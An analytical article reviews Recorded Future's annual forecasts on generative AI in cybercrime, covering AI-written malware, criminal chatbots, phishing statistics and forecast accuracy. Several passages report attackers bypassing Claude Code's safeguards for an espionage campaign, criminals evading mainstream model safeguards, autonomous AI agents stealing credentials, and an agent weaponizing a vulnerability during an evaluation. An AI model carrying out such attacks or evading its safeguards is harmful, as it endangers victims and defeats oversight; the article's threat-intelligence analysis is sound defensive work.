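# Recorded Future's annual threat reports and predictions on generative AI

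## How the reports make predictions and grade them

Recorded Future is a Boston-based threat-intelligence company. It collects information on who attacks computer networks, what tools they use and why, and sells it to organisations worried about being attacked. Its threat research division, Insikt Group, employs analysts and security researchers with backgrounds in government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence. Each year Insikt Group publishes a long public report on cyber threats that ends with forecasts for the year ahead. Since 2023, some of those forecasts have been about generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. The best-known generative AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

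A few terms recur in the reports. A threat actor is a person, group or state agency that carries out or attempts malicious activity online. Malware is malicious software. Phishing is tricking people with fraudulent messages, and spearphishing is phishing tailored to one person or organisation. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to shape public opinion, often run by or for a state.

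### The company and its interests

Recorded Future's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists more than 1,500 businesses and government organisations among the company's customers. Its *2026 State of Security* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,900, across 80 countries. Mastercard agreed in September 2024 to buy Recorded Future for $2.65 billion and completed the purchase that December. The company profiles in the two annual reports since then do not mention Mastercard.

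Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threats it forecasts because it sells defences against them. Four of the six chapters in its February 2026 report end with a passage headed "How Recorded Future Can Help", and the one at the end of the AI chapter advertises automated threat hunting and AI-written summaries. The company also owns a news site, The Record, and the annual reports link to its stories as sources. A story in The Record and a finding by Insikt Group may both be sound, but neither independently confirms the other.

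The forecasts do not always lean towards alarm. Recorded Future also sells its judgement, and customers who chase imaginary threats will eventually notice. Insikt Group has played AI down more than once. It called 2025 "not a breakout year" for AI-driven cyber operations, and it built AIM3, a scale of how far malware depends on AI, to separate hype from signal. The firm's commercial interest is only a reason to check its claims against other evidence.

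### The starting position in January 2023

Recorded Future's Insikt Group published *I, Chatbot*, its first long assessment of ChatGPT, on January 26, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The analysts judged that the more immediate danger came from people outside government with little technical skill. They listed "script kiddies" (novices who run other people's code), hacktivists, scammers, spammers and payment-card fraudsters. They thought states could also abuse ChatGPT for espionage, information operations and disruptive attacks, but considered these uses less immediate. They argued that ChatGPT lowered barriers to entry by offering working code and fluent English to people who could produce neither. State agencies already employ people with these skills.

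The evidence came partly from criminal forums, where Insikt Group found about 1,582 references to threat actors discussing or sharing code from ChatGPT. When the analysts tried the chatbot themselves, it wrote phishing emails without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often expose them. It also wrote a "clipper", malware that waits for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the attacker's.

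Recorded Future acknowledged that the forum evidence was thin. Most of the posts on malware were speculation, much of the shared code resembled code that was already public, and most antivirus products would probably have caught it. Some sellers were advertising trivial scripts as "ChatGPT malware" to cheat novices. Nothing the analysts found was as serious as ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. They found proofs of concept, which show that a technique can work, but hardly any victims. The threats they described were phishing, malware and disinformation, and most of the later AI forecasts fall into the same three categories.

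### The series

The *2022 Annual Report* followed on March 2, 2023. Its outlook makes one AI-related forecast, that better phishing services and social engineering campaigns were "highly likely to increase drastically" as machine-learning tools became more accessible. (Social engineering means manipulating people rather than machines.) The outlook does not name ChatGPT, although Recorded Future had published *I, Chatbot* five weeks earlier.

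AI takes up much more of Recorded Future's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), published on March 21, 2024, but Insikt Group still wrote that disruptive applications of generative AI were "likely still years off". Recorded Future's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) followed on January 28, 2025. The company then changed the title to name the year ahead, so the report reviewing 2025 is the *2026 State of Security*, published on February 12, 2026, and there is no "2025 Annual Report". The report refers to six forecasts for 2026 but lists seven.

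Recorded Future publishes each set of forecasts after the year it covers has begun. The 2024 set came out when more than a fifth of that year had passed.

### Probability words and bold forecasts

In the reports of January 2025 and February 2026, Recorded Future states that its expressions of likelihood follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the analytic standard that the US intelligence agencies have used since January 2015. The directive fixes what each probability word means, so that a writer's "likely" and a reader's "likely" are the same thing. Recorded Future does not print the percentages. In the directive they are:

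| Term in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, when Insikt Group calls something "very likely", it means odds of at least four to one. Out of ten forecasts marked "likely", between two and four or five should fail. A forecaster whose "likely" events always happened would be underconfident.

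In practice the scale covers only part of what Insikt Group predicts. Many forecasts carry no probability word at all, only "expects", "anticipates" or a bare "will". Others attach one to something nobody can measure. The forecast from March 2023 is an example: no count of phishing campaigns would settle whether they had increased "drastically". ("Highly likely" is not in the directive's list either, though its meaning is clear enough.)

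In Recorded Future's March 2024 report, Insikt Group explained how it chose what to forecast. A forecaster can be too safe and tell defenders nothing new, or too aggressive and misdirect their attention. For 2024, Insikt Group preferred to err on the side of aggression because it wanted defenders to get ahead of newer or less-reported dangers. It also thought that specific claims, even ones a reader might dispute, help people plan a defence better than general statements about well-known threats. A year later, it described the forecasts as those it had thought "either the most accurate or most worth considering".

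Including bold predictions because they are worth considering is a defensible policy for a warning service, whose users accept some false alarms. But it fits poorly with ICD 203, because a prediction can be worth considering without being probable. A forecaster can meet both aims by marking a bold claim "unlikely, but plan for it". Insikt Group seldom does this. It mostly words its bold claims with "likely", "very likely" or "will", so a reader cannot tell which ones the analysts believed and which they included to provoke useful thought.

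### How Insikt Group grades itself

The grading method has changed with every report. In March 2024 Insikt Group reviewed three major predictions from the *2022 Annual Report* and concluded that they had broadly held, with some nuances. Insikt Group chose those three itself, and forecasters who choose which predictions to review usually do well.

The January 2025 report was an improvement because it reprinted all nine forecasts from the previous year, each beside an outcome and a label. Insikt Group rated three "accurate", two "mostly accurate", and one each "partially accurate", "somewhat accurate", "mostly inaccurate" and "inaccurate". The table does not define these labels, so it is unclear how "partially" differs from "somewhat".

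Recorded Future graded some of its predictions generously. Insikt Group had predicted that a ransomware group would compromise hundreds of targets through file-transfer software, with an impact comparable to the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, one such product. In the last week of 2024, the group CL0P announced a campaign of this kind, with at least 60 victim companies. Recorded Future rated the prediction "mostly accurate", though it acknowledged that the campaign fell short of the MOVEit attacks.

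Another forecast was that most ransomware attacks would involve remote-work technology, such as cloud storage and private-network software. Insikt Group marked it "accurate", citing 165 companies affected by the breach of Snowflake, a cloud-storage provider, and a twelvefold rise in references to remote-management tools in attacks. Neither figure measures the share of ransomware attacks that involved remote-work technology. Counts of references also depend on how much text Recorded Future collects. In March 2024 the company conceded that a 135% rise in the stolen credentials it had logged was partly due to adding sources.

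Insikt Group marked a numerical forecast "inaccurate". It had expected reported attacks through the software supply chain to grow by at least 15%, but they stayed about level.

The harder problem is that some entries make two claims but get one grade. The clearest case is the entry on regulation in the March 2024 report. Its first claim was that lawmakers would turn from regulating software safety to reforming liability law, which would make it easier to sue companies for insecure code. The second was that AI companies would "likely shift toward synthetic data", or machine-generated training material, to avoid privacy and copyright trouble, speed up development and lower the risk of attackers poisoning the data.

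The two claims are almost unrelated and had different outcomes. The European Union changed its civil law to treat software like any other product for liability, and the Biden administration called for research on measuring software security. But AI companies kept finding real data to train on, with little pushback from regulators or the public. Insikt Group linked to news of Reddit's licensing deal with Google and The Atlantic's with OpenAI. It graded the whole entry "somewhat accurate", so a reader who sees only that label can't tell that, on Insikt Group's own evidence, the liability claim deserved a good grade and the AI claim a poor one.

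Even the poor grade should be treated with caution, because a company can license real text and generate synthetic text at the same time, and Insikt Group gave no figures on synthetic data. It showed that real data had not run out, which was not the question it had set out to answer.

Bundling claims also changes the odds that a prediction comes true. If two unrelated claims each have a 70% chance, the chance that both come true is 49%, so an entry that joins two "likely" claims with "and" has only about an even chance of being fully right. Joining claims with "or" raises the odds instead. The forecast of a major AI-related breach in 2025 does both. It lists two possible causes, either of which would count, and adds that a rented online application would probably play a part.

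In February 2026, Insikt Group stopped using the labels. It reviewed all seven of its forecasts for 2025, giving each a short headline and a few paragraphs. Some headlines show that the forecast was wrong. The forecast that the United States would harmonise its cyber regulations is followed by "The US Moves Away from Regulations", and the one that cryptocurrency fraud would destabilise the market is followed by "Crypto Market Remains Stable, Though Fraud Persists". Other headlines leave it unclear whether the forecast was right, and readers cannot compare the year's record with the previous year's.

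A written assessment does handle a forecast with several parts better than a single label. Recorded Future predicted for 2025 that both companies and threat actors would rely on generative AI to modernize their code, with companies making theirs safer and threat actors making malware more modular. When it reviewed the forecast, it treated the spread of AI coding and the official push for safer programming languages as two trends and found that they had not converged. It did not report on the malware part of the forecast.

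### The forecasts that concern AI

The table lists the AI-related forecasts in the four annual reports. In it, software as a service (SaaS) means applications that a company rents and uses over the internet. A synthetic identity is an invented or partly stolen persona, often supported by AI-made documents, voice or video. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker.

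| Report | Forecast | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, March 2023 | Better phishing services and social engineering, helped by accessible machine-learning tools, "highly likely to increase drastically" | Phishing and impersonation |
| Recorded Future, March 2024 | Disruptive applications of generative AI "likely still years off" | General |
| Recorded Future, March 2024 | Phishing "will increasingly become" spearphishing as criminals learn to use generative AI | Phishing and impersonation |
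| Recorded Future, March 2024 | Public awareness of deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) and disinformation "will be more disruptive than" the hostile campaigns themselves | Influence operations |
| Recorded Future, March 2024 | AI companies "will likely shift toward synthetic data" | AI industry |
| Recorded Future, January 2025 | A major breach "will very likely result" from generative AI in company workflows or from AI impersonation, with a SaaS application "likely" involved | Phishing and impersonation |
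| Recorded Future, January 2025 | Companies and threat actors "will very likely rely on generative AI increasingly" to modernise code, including malware | Malware and automated attacks |
| Recorded Future, January 2025 | Hostile states "likely" to use generative AI mainly for inauthentic content in 2025, not for malware or other attacks | Influence operations; malware |
| Recorded Future, January 2025 | Efforts to limit political AI content "will likely be deprioritized" in the coming years | Influence operations |
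| Recorded Future, February 2026 | AI-made audio and video "will almost certainly" make social engineering and business email fraud more convincing and scalable | Phishing and impersonation |
| Recorded Future, February 2026 | More states and criminals will place synthetic identities in company jobs, including personnel and finance (no probability word) | Phishing and impersonation |
| Recorded Future, February 2026 | Malicious prompts, including prompt injection, "will increasingly replace malware as the preferred intrusion method" | Malware and automated attacks |
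| Recorded Future, February 2026 | Ransomware groups "will almost certainly continue to experiment" with AI for phishing, tuning malware and negotiating ransoms | Malware and automated attacks |
| Recorded Future, February 2026 | Attackers "will very likely move" from manipulating search results to manipulating AI answers | Influence operations; fraud |

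## AI-written malware and automated attacks

Recorded Future's judgement about AI and malware has changed little since 2024. It holds that AI makes human attackers faster, but that attacks that run without humans have not yet appeared. This was a fair description of 2024 and 2025, but it stopped being accurate in the second half of 2026.

### From "years off" to "out of reach"

In March 2024, Recorded Future said that AI that plans and carries out complex attacks by itself was "largely speculative" and had not been seen in real attacks. Insikt Group was almost certain that attackers would eventually use AI for more sophisticated work, but they first had to deal with the problems every LLM user had in 2023. The models made things up, could handle only a limited amount of text at once, and needed computing power and specialised data. The analysts thought this gave defenders time to prepare,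 but did not estimate how much.

Insikt Group also tested malicious uses of AI that month, in an exercise called "Adversarial Intelligence". Recorded Future later wrote that, for the malware test, the analysts used an LLM to help an existing data-stealing program evade a common type of detection rule. The security firm HYAS built two similar demonstrations, EyeSpy and BlackMamba. All three were proofs of concept, so they are not evidence of how often criminals did the same.

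By January 2025, OpenAI had confirmed that state-backed groups used its models to help develop malware, and researchers had found malicious scripts with signs of AI authorship. Still, Recorded Future concluded that nobody had succeeded in using generative AI to develop or deliver fully automated malware. It forecast that hostile states were "likely" to use the technology in 2025 mainly for inauthentic content. Insikt Group gave three reasons: LLMs produced old tricks that existing defences could detect, they learned from existing malware and could not invent entirely new techniques, and their output was generally less complex than what people wrote.

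These are good reasons to doubt that AI would produce unstoppable malware, but weaker reasons to think states would not bother using AI to write malware. Attackers seldom need new techniques. Recorded Future found that most ransomware operations in 2025 exploited vulnerabilities that were already public. A tool that carries out known techniques quickly and cheaply is therefore useful to attackers.

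Insikt Group never graded this forecast, which appeared in the AI chapter rather than the closing list of predictions. The best-known evidence against it is LameHug, a data-stealing program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team discovered in 2025. While running, LameHug requests commands from an online LLM to explore the victim's computer. *AI Malware*, an undated Recorded Future post, notes a moderately confident attribution to APT28, a Russian state group, and suggests that LameHug may be the first AI malware used in a state operation. But a single case cannot refute the forecast, which was about what states would mainly do. Settling it would take a count of both kinds of use, which Recorded Future did not provide.

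In February 2026, Recorded Future wrote that full automation "remains out of reach" because criminals had the same trouble as legitimate users in making autonomous systems reliable. Recorded Future's undated note *Emerging AI Threats* gives a long campaign to steal data from a sensitive target as an example of what current models could not manage. The argument was sound, but it would hold only until ordinary companies had reliable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), because criminals would then have them too.

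### The market for criminal chatbots

Criminals can buy chatbots that have no safety rules. In March 2024, Recorded Future cited an Indiana University study from the end of 2023 that found 14 LLMs for malicious services, generally sold by subscription, and 198 malicious open-source projects. Many of them promised malware, phishing emails or ready-made scam sites. These numbers measure only what was on offer, and Insikt Group cautioned that there was still no definitive study of whether AI-made malware or scams had any effect in practice.

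Recorded Future later described many of the early AI products for criminals, such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkBARD, as short-lived, fraudulent or little more than a front end for an ordinary chatbot. It counted three new ones in 2025: Nytheon AI, Xanthorox AI and GhostGPT. Nytheon and Xanthorox looked more professional, with modular designs and ethical disclaimers meant to deflect scrutiny. Yet Insikt Group found that criminals could get everything the three offered by evading the safeguards on a mainstream model.

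Other companies' research supports this. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), earlier "dark LLM" services largely failed to deliver, and criminals who ran their own models were struggling too. Forum users put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Cisco threat researcher Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs from attackers' own machines, which ran ordinary products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. The number of criminal chatbots for sale is therefore a poor guide to the threat, and Recorded Future was right to play them down.

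### The five levels of AIM3

Recorded Future defines AI malware as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI for its development or while it runs. AIM3 sorts such software, and the operations around it, into five levels. The company does not specify what evidence would move a case up a level, so the last column below is inferred from its definitions.

| Level | What it means | Example | Evidence needed to move up |
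|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Prototypes and demonstrations, including academic ones | PromptLock, ransomware from an academic project | A real attacker uses it |
| 2. Adopting | Attackers use AI for familiar work such as phishing emails, research and coding | OSSTUN, a tool for controlling hacked machines that the state-sponsored group RedGolf developed with Google's Gemini | AI does work during the attack itself |
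| 3. Optimizing | AI is part of the attack, for example generating commands on the victim's machine | LameHug | AI plans and carries out several steps under human supervision |
| 4. Transforming | AI-first operations plan and use tools, with a human in the loop | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 | Nobody supervises the campaign at any stage |
| 5. Scaling | AI agents run whole campaigns without human oversight | None | – |

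Evidence for the higher levels of the scale is harder to obtain. An analyst who recovers a piece of malware can see that it contacts an LLM, which is enough for Level 3. But the analyst cannot tell from the file alone whether a person approved each step of the operation, and would need the attacker's records or the AI company's logs to find out.

AIM3 is a useful check on headlines about AI malware. In November 2025, Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had discovered at least five malware families that use AI to change themselves and hide. One of Google's finds that year, PROMPTFLUX, uses Gemini to rewrite its code, but Google labelled it experimental and Recorded Future put it at Level 1 of AIM3.

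PROMPTFLUX also exposes a weakness in the scale, which combines whether real attackers use a tool with how much of the work AI does. PROMPTFLUX relies on an LLM while it runs, which fits Level 3, but its experimental status keeps it at Level 1. Recorded Future places Villager, a Chinese framework for testing a network's defences by attacking it, at Level 3, even though it calls the framework "AI-native", a term it uses to define Level 4.

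Recorded Future does not always follow its own classification. Its February 2026 report cited PromptLock as an example of "several ransomware campaigns that integrate AI", but according to the company's own AIM3 post, PromptLock was a proof of concept, not a campaign.

### The dispute over Level 4

Anthropic reported the only Level 4 case. According to Recorded Future, Anthropic said Chinese state actors bypassed the safeguards of its coding agent, Claude Code, and used it for various tasks across the stages of an attack. Anthropic called this the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage attack. Critics replied that people still had to intervene at some decision points, for about 10% of the work.

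Recorded Future defines Level 4 as requiring a human in the loop, so that criticism only rules out Level 5, as the AIM3 post acknowledges. But in the annual report, Recorded Future mentioned the need for "meaningful human oversight" when it called the Level 4 rating contested, and added that no threat actor had credibly demonstrated a "truly AI-orchestrated cyber operation". This sets a stricter standard without saying so. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and people made a few decisions, "orchestrated" seems a reasonable word for it.

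The better objection is that outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust, because it described activity on Anthropic's own service. Recorded Future complains that vendors rush out "first-ever" claims that nobody else can verify, and lists Anthropic's among four such claims between July and November 2025. The lack of verification is a reason to be cautious about what happened, but not to think that the events Anthropic described fall short of Level 4.

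### VoidLink and the forecast of modular malware

In its review of its 2025 forecasts, Insikt Group left open whether attackers had used AI to write more modular malware, which is made of parts that an attacker can add or swap. The best evidence comes from the Israeli security company Check Point.

In January 2026, Check Point Research exposed VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux computers with more than 30 plug-ins for use after a break-in. Check Point at first took it for a larger effort by an advanced actor, but then the developer's security mistakes revealed the planning documents. According to Check Point's reconstruction, one person set the goals and constraints, and a commercial AI coding tool drew up a plan and wrote the code in stages while the developer reviewed the results. This produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point would have expected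 the work to take three teams 30 weeks. The first working version dates from about December 4, 2025, near the end of the forecast year.

The forecast came true in at least one striking case. One case does not establish a trend, but Recorded Future also found, in a different chapter of its February 2026 report, that attackers had used AI throughout malware development in 2025, mostly to save effort. Insikt Group did not grade its forecast, though it could have claimed some success.

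VoidLink shows a limitation of AIM3, though, which measures how attackers use AI rather than how dangerous the result is. AI wrote the code but, by Check Point's account, did not run the attack, so the definitions put VoidLink at Level 2, alongside phishing emails drafted with a chatbot.

VoidLink also complicates the expectation in *I, Chatbot* that unskilled people were the more immediate danger, because its developer already knew a great deal about security. Most of the forum users whom Check Point Research observed typed requests for malware as if into a search engine, and got unsophisticated results. An intrusion on June 3, 2026 looks closer to what those users were doing. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the security firm Huntress recovered an AI-written script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED".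 The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, used the script to list the network's users and computers, and otherwise followed a familiar pattern.

### How much AI malware reaches victims

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) has the strongest numbers in favour of Recorded Future's scepticism. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, searched for them on its customers' machines, and found 12. The others were mostly demonstrations, samples that security teams used to test their defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

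The study is less current than its title suggests, because its data from customers' machines run from December 2024 to June 2025 and end before Anthropic's espionage case and VoidLink. Some of the 12 samples contain little AI. The most widespread was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, which Unit 42 treats as an example of AI branding. Another was included because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. Most of the rest were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think an LLM partly wrote. Unit 42 counted seven versions from the first six days of January 2025.

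A larger problem is that Unit 42 could have missed AI-written malware, because it searched for the digital fingerprints of known files, which match only exact copies. AI makes it easy to write a new script for each victim, as the attacker in the Huntress case seems to have done, and no list of known files would include that script. Even experts can miss AI's role when they examine the malware itself, as happened with VoidLink. The result of 12 in 405 is good evidence that most of what researchers call AI malware was not attacking Palo Alto's customers in early 2025, but it is of little use for estimating how many attacks used AI.

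Insikt Group forecast that ransomware groups would keep experimenting with AI in 2026. FunkSec had apparently been writing ransomware with an LLM a year earlier, so the forecast was almost certain to come true, and it gives defenders little help with planning.

### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

Google's findings at the start of 2026 roughly matched Recorded Future's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as the *2026 State of Security*, describes attackers who had become more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. In June, Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts tied to malicious cyber activity and compared them with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They questioned the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, indicates how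 dangerous they are.

Stronger evidence came in September. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes Google's finding that a financially motivated group used a team of autonomous AI agents to steal thousands of credentials. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said it was now safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

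More cases followed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security firm TrendAI analysed. In November, Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) described campaigns in which attackers automated intrusions across several platforms, using autonomous agents with standard hacking tools. In August, Unit 42, where Dekel and Fakterman work, had called AI malware mostly proof-of-concept code. The two findings are compatible, since the August study was a search for malicious files in older data and an agent that uses standard tools may not need new malware.

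The tools are also spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control panels for one AI hacking framework, most of which appeared after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub. The figure does not measure how many attacks or victims there were, if any.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database that gives a rough idea of the trend, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and in the other 197 it assisted a human.

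| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The rise in the totals means little, because the database counts published reports and interest in the subject has grown. The rise in the share, from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, is more meaningful, although autonomous attacks may also attract more publicity than others. Only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers as sources.

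On these figures, Recorded Future was right that 2025 was "not a breakout year". Its statement that full automation was out of reach held true for only about seven months. The credential thefts that Google described look like at least Level 4, and would be Level 5 if nobody supervised the agents. The older forecast, from March 2024, that disruptive uses were "likely still years off" was more accurate, since the Google case came about two and a half years later, but "years" would have fitted almost any date after 2025.

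Recorded Future has been slow to change its assessment of AI malware. Its *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), published on September 3, still placed most AI malware at Levels 1 to 3. The report's newest examples included PromptSpy, which the security firm ESET identified and calls the first known Android malware to use generative AI as it runs. ESET described such malware as "still rare" and thought that LLM safeguards were probably slowing its adoption. Insikt Group's rating may well be correct for malware in the narrow sense, but an agent can use standard tools to carry out an attack that a survey of malware would barely cover.

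### What models can do and what criminals do

Recorded Future conceded in the same September report that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that autonomous agents can find a vulnerability, weaponize it and use it with limited human intervention. OpenAI had disclosed this as a security incident during a model evaluation, so it demonstrates what AI agents can do but is not evidence of how criminals are using them.

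Defenders' use of AI shows how quickly the models have improved. Recorded Future cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser. Earlier testing with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes. But Insikt Group pointed out that attackers who find a flaw must still confirm that it is real, build a reliable way to exploit it and get enough in return, so only a small proportion of newly found flaws are likely to become a threat.

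Criminals also face obstacles that a company testing its own software does not. A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past the model's safeguards and avoid a ban, and a security team may notice the intrusion. Criminals can instead run a model privately, but Check Point found in early 2026 that such models performed worse. These obstacles can explain why reported attacks lag behind what the best models can do. Recorded Future listed different obstacles in 2024 and 2025, which concerned the limits of the models themselves.

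## Phishing, impersonation and breaches involving AI

Recorded Future expected generative AI to help with deception before hacking, and the evidence supports that prediction. The company's specific forecasts about deception have been less accurate. AI-written spearphishing arrived later than predicted, and whether the major AI breach forecast for 2025 happened depends on how one interprets the forecast.

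### The spearphishing forecast for 2024

In March 2024, Recorded Future forecast that phishing would increasingly become spearphishing as criminals learned to use generative AI for "highly personalized campaigns that are difficult to detect". The reasoning was plausible. Criminals used to reserve convincing personalized messages for valuable targets because each one took research and care. An LLM could reduce that work enough for criminals to send such messages to everyone.

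Ten months later, Recorded Future rated the entry "partially accurate". The accurate part was the forecast that attackers would concentrate on stealing credentials, which the company called "spot-on". On the half about AI, Insikt Group wrote that studies had shown the potential for better phishing emails, but that it had not yet seen AI spearphishing at scale. It did have evidence of some use, because OpenAI had confirmed that state-backed groups were generating spearphishing lures with its models. Insikt Group also reported that phishing made up 46% of the initial access techniques it recorded in 2024. That figure does not separate tailored messages from bulk ones, so it can't show a shift from one to the other.

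### Where the 1,265% figure came from

Sixteen days after admitting that it had no evidence of AI spearphishing at scale, Recorded Future made a much stronger claim in a blog post for chief information security officers (CISOs). *From Geopolitics to AI, 6 Key Threat Intelligence Trends for CISOs* (Singh, Lu and Keeling, 2025) lists a "1,265% increase in AI-enabled phishing attacks (2022-2023)" among its key statistics. Further down, it says only that a reported 1,265% rise in phishing "has been attributed to" the release of LLMs such as ChatGPT.

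The number comes from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells AI-based protection against phishing. SlashNext measured the growth in all the malicious phishing messages it detected between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, whether or not AI wrote them. It linked the rise to AI mainly by its timing. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, argued that an increase of more than 1,000% around the launch of ChatGPT "is not a coincidence".

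Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) also points out that SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day but did not disclose how many messages it had scanned to find them. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether phishing became more common or SlashNext checked more mail.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public, found a decrease over the same period. The figures below come from its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) and, for 2025, its *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* page.

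| Quarter | Phishing attacks observed by APWG |
|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 1,350,037 |
| Q1 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| Q2 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| Q3 2023 | 999,956 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 |

Between the first and last quarters of SlashNext's comparison, APWG's total fell by 26%. Unlike SlashNext, APWG counts each phishing website as one attack, however many emails lead to it, so its total could miss a surge in emails. But APWG also counts distinct email subject lines, and these fell from about 253,000 to about 94,000. By contrast, Vade's *Q3 2023 Phishing and Malware Report* shows that the number of phishing emails detected by this email-security company rose from 180.4 million to 493.2 million from one quarter to the next. Each organisation sees different mail, and none of these totals shows which messages AI wrote.

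Later versions of the claim were bigger or vaguer. According to BetaNews' *Malicious emails increase over 300 percent*, SlashNext went on to report a 4,151% increase in malicious emails since ChatGPT's launch. *AI phishing explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, describes 1,265% as a surge in "AI-linked attacks since 2023" and credits the figure to a 2025 report by the training company KnowBe4. That figure originally referred to an increase in all phishing over an earlier period.

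Recorded Future made the first of these changes in its blog post. The company was more careful in its annual report, which is the better source for its considered view.

### How well AI phishing works and how common it is

Experiments suggest that AI can write phishing emails about as well as skilled people. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which an LLM's "lateral" phishing emails, which appear to come from inside the victim's organisation, were as effective as those written by communications professionals. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) also cites research in which AI-written phishing achieved click rates comparable to those of human-written attacks. It adds that traditional filters, which rely on fixed rules and keywords, do much worse when an LLM rephrases the message.

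AI that matches a professional is useful to criminals because most of them do not employ one. But spearphishing requires knowledge of the target as well as good prose. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that several LLMs wrote using people's public social media posts with real spearphishing emails from APWG's collection. The AI-written emails scored between 75% and 92% on personalisation, against 8.6% for the real ones. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the social media material rather than to the models' fluency.

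Other LLMs did the scoring, so the result does not directly measure how many people would click. However, even the messages that the researchers classed as spearphishing contained little about the recipient, which suggests that many attackers had not been doing the research that the 2024 forecast expected AI to do for them.

That research can be automated too. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Czybik and colleagues used web searches and an LLM to write tailored emails, delivered them to around 7,700 people and measured clicks. If academics can run spearphishing on that scale, organised criminals can as well.

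Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (June 2026) reports findings by the security firm Huntress on device-code phishing, which abuses a Microsoft login method meant for devices without a proper keyboard. The attacker requests a code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. Once the victim has logged in and passed any extra security check, the attacker receives a token that gives access to the account. Huntress found no two lures alike across hundreds of incidents. It called this some of the first evidence that prominent criminal groups were combining generative AI with automated workflows to industrialise phishing.

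Huntress inferred the use of AI from the variety of the messages. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since ordinary software can also vary a template. Huntress also found that device-code phishing rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Like SlashNext's number, this figure covers a type of attack and doesn't show what share AI wrote.

Surveys of victims are weaker evidence. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), more than one in four organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks. Victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote an email, so their answers partly reflect what they have read about AI.

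The forecast was right about the direction but one to two years early. Recorded Future found that phishing kits for rent integrated AI during 2025, and the Huntress evidence dates from 2026. A defender who acted on the forecast in 2024 would have lost little by preparing early.

### Was there a major AI breach in 2025?

In January 2025, Recorded Future went further and predicted that a major breach would "very likely" result either from companies building generative AI into their work or from attackers using AI to impersonate people, with a SaaS application "likely" playing a role in either case. Insikt Group pointed to new video generators from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and gave the example of a scammer making a fake video call to a company's IT help desk to gain access to its systems.

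A year later, Recorded Future concluded that AI exploits and SaaS exploits had "not yet meaningfully merged", although criminals were advertising deepfakes that worked in nearly real time and North Korean operatives had used deepfakes to pose as IT workers. Insikt Group suggested that AI might be more useful elsewhere, or that people were still very effective at exploiting SaaS without it.

This verdict is narrower than the forecast. The main claim was that AI would lead to a major breach, and the involvement of SaaS was a less certain detail. If "very likely" means 90% and "likely" means 70%, the forecast implied only a 63% chance of a major AI breach that also involved SaaS. Insikt Group did not say whether a major AI breach had happened without SaaS, which would have been enough to make the main claim correct.

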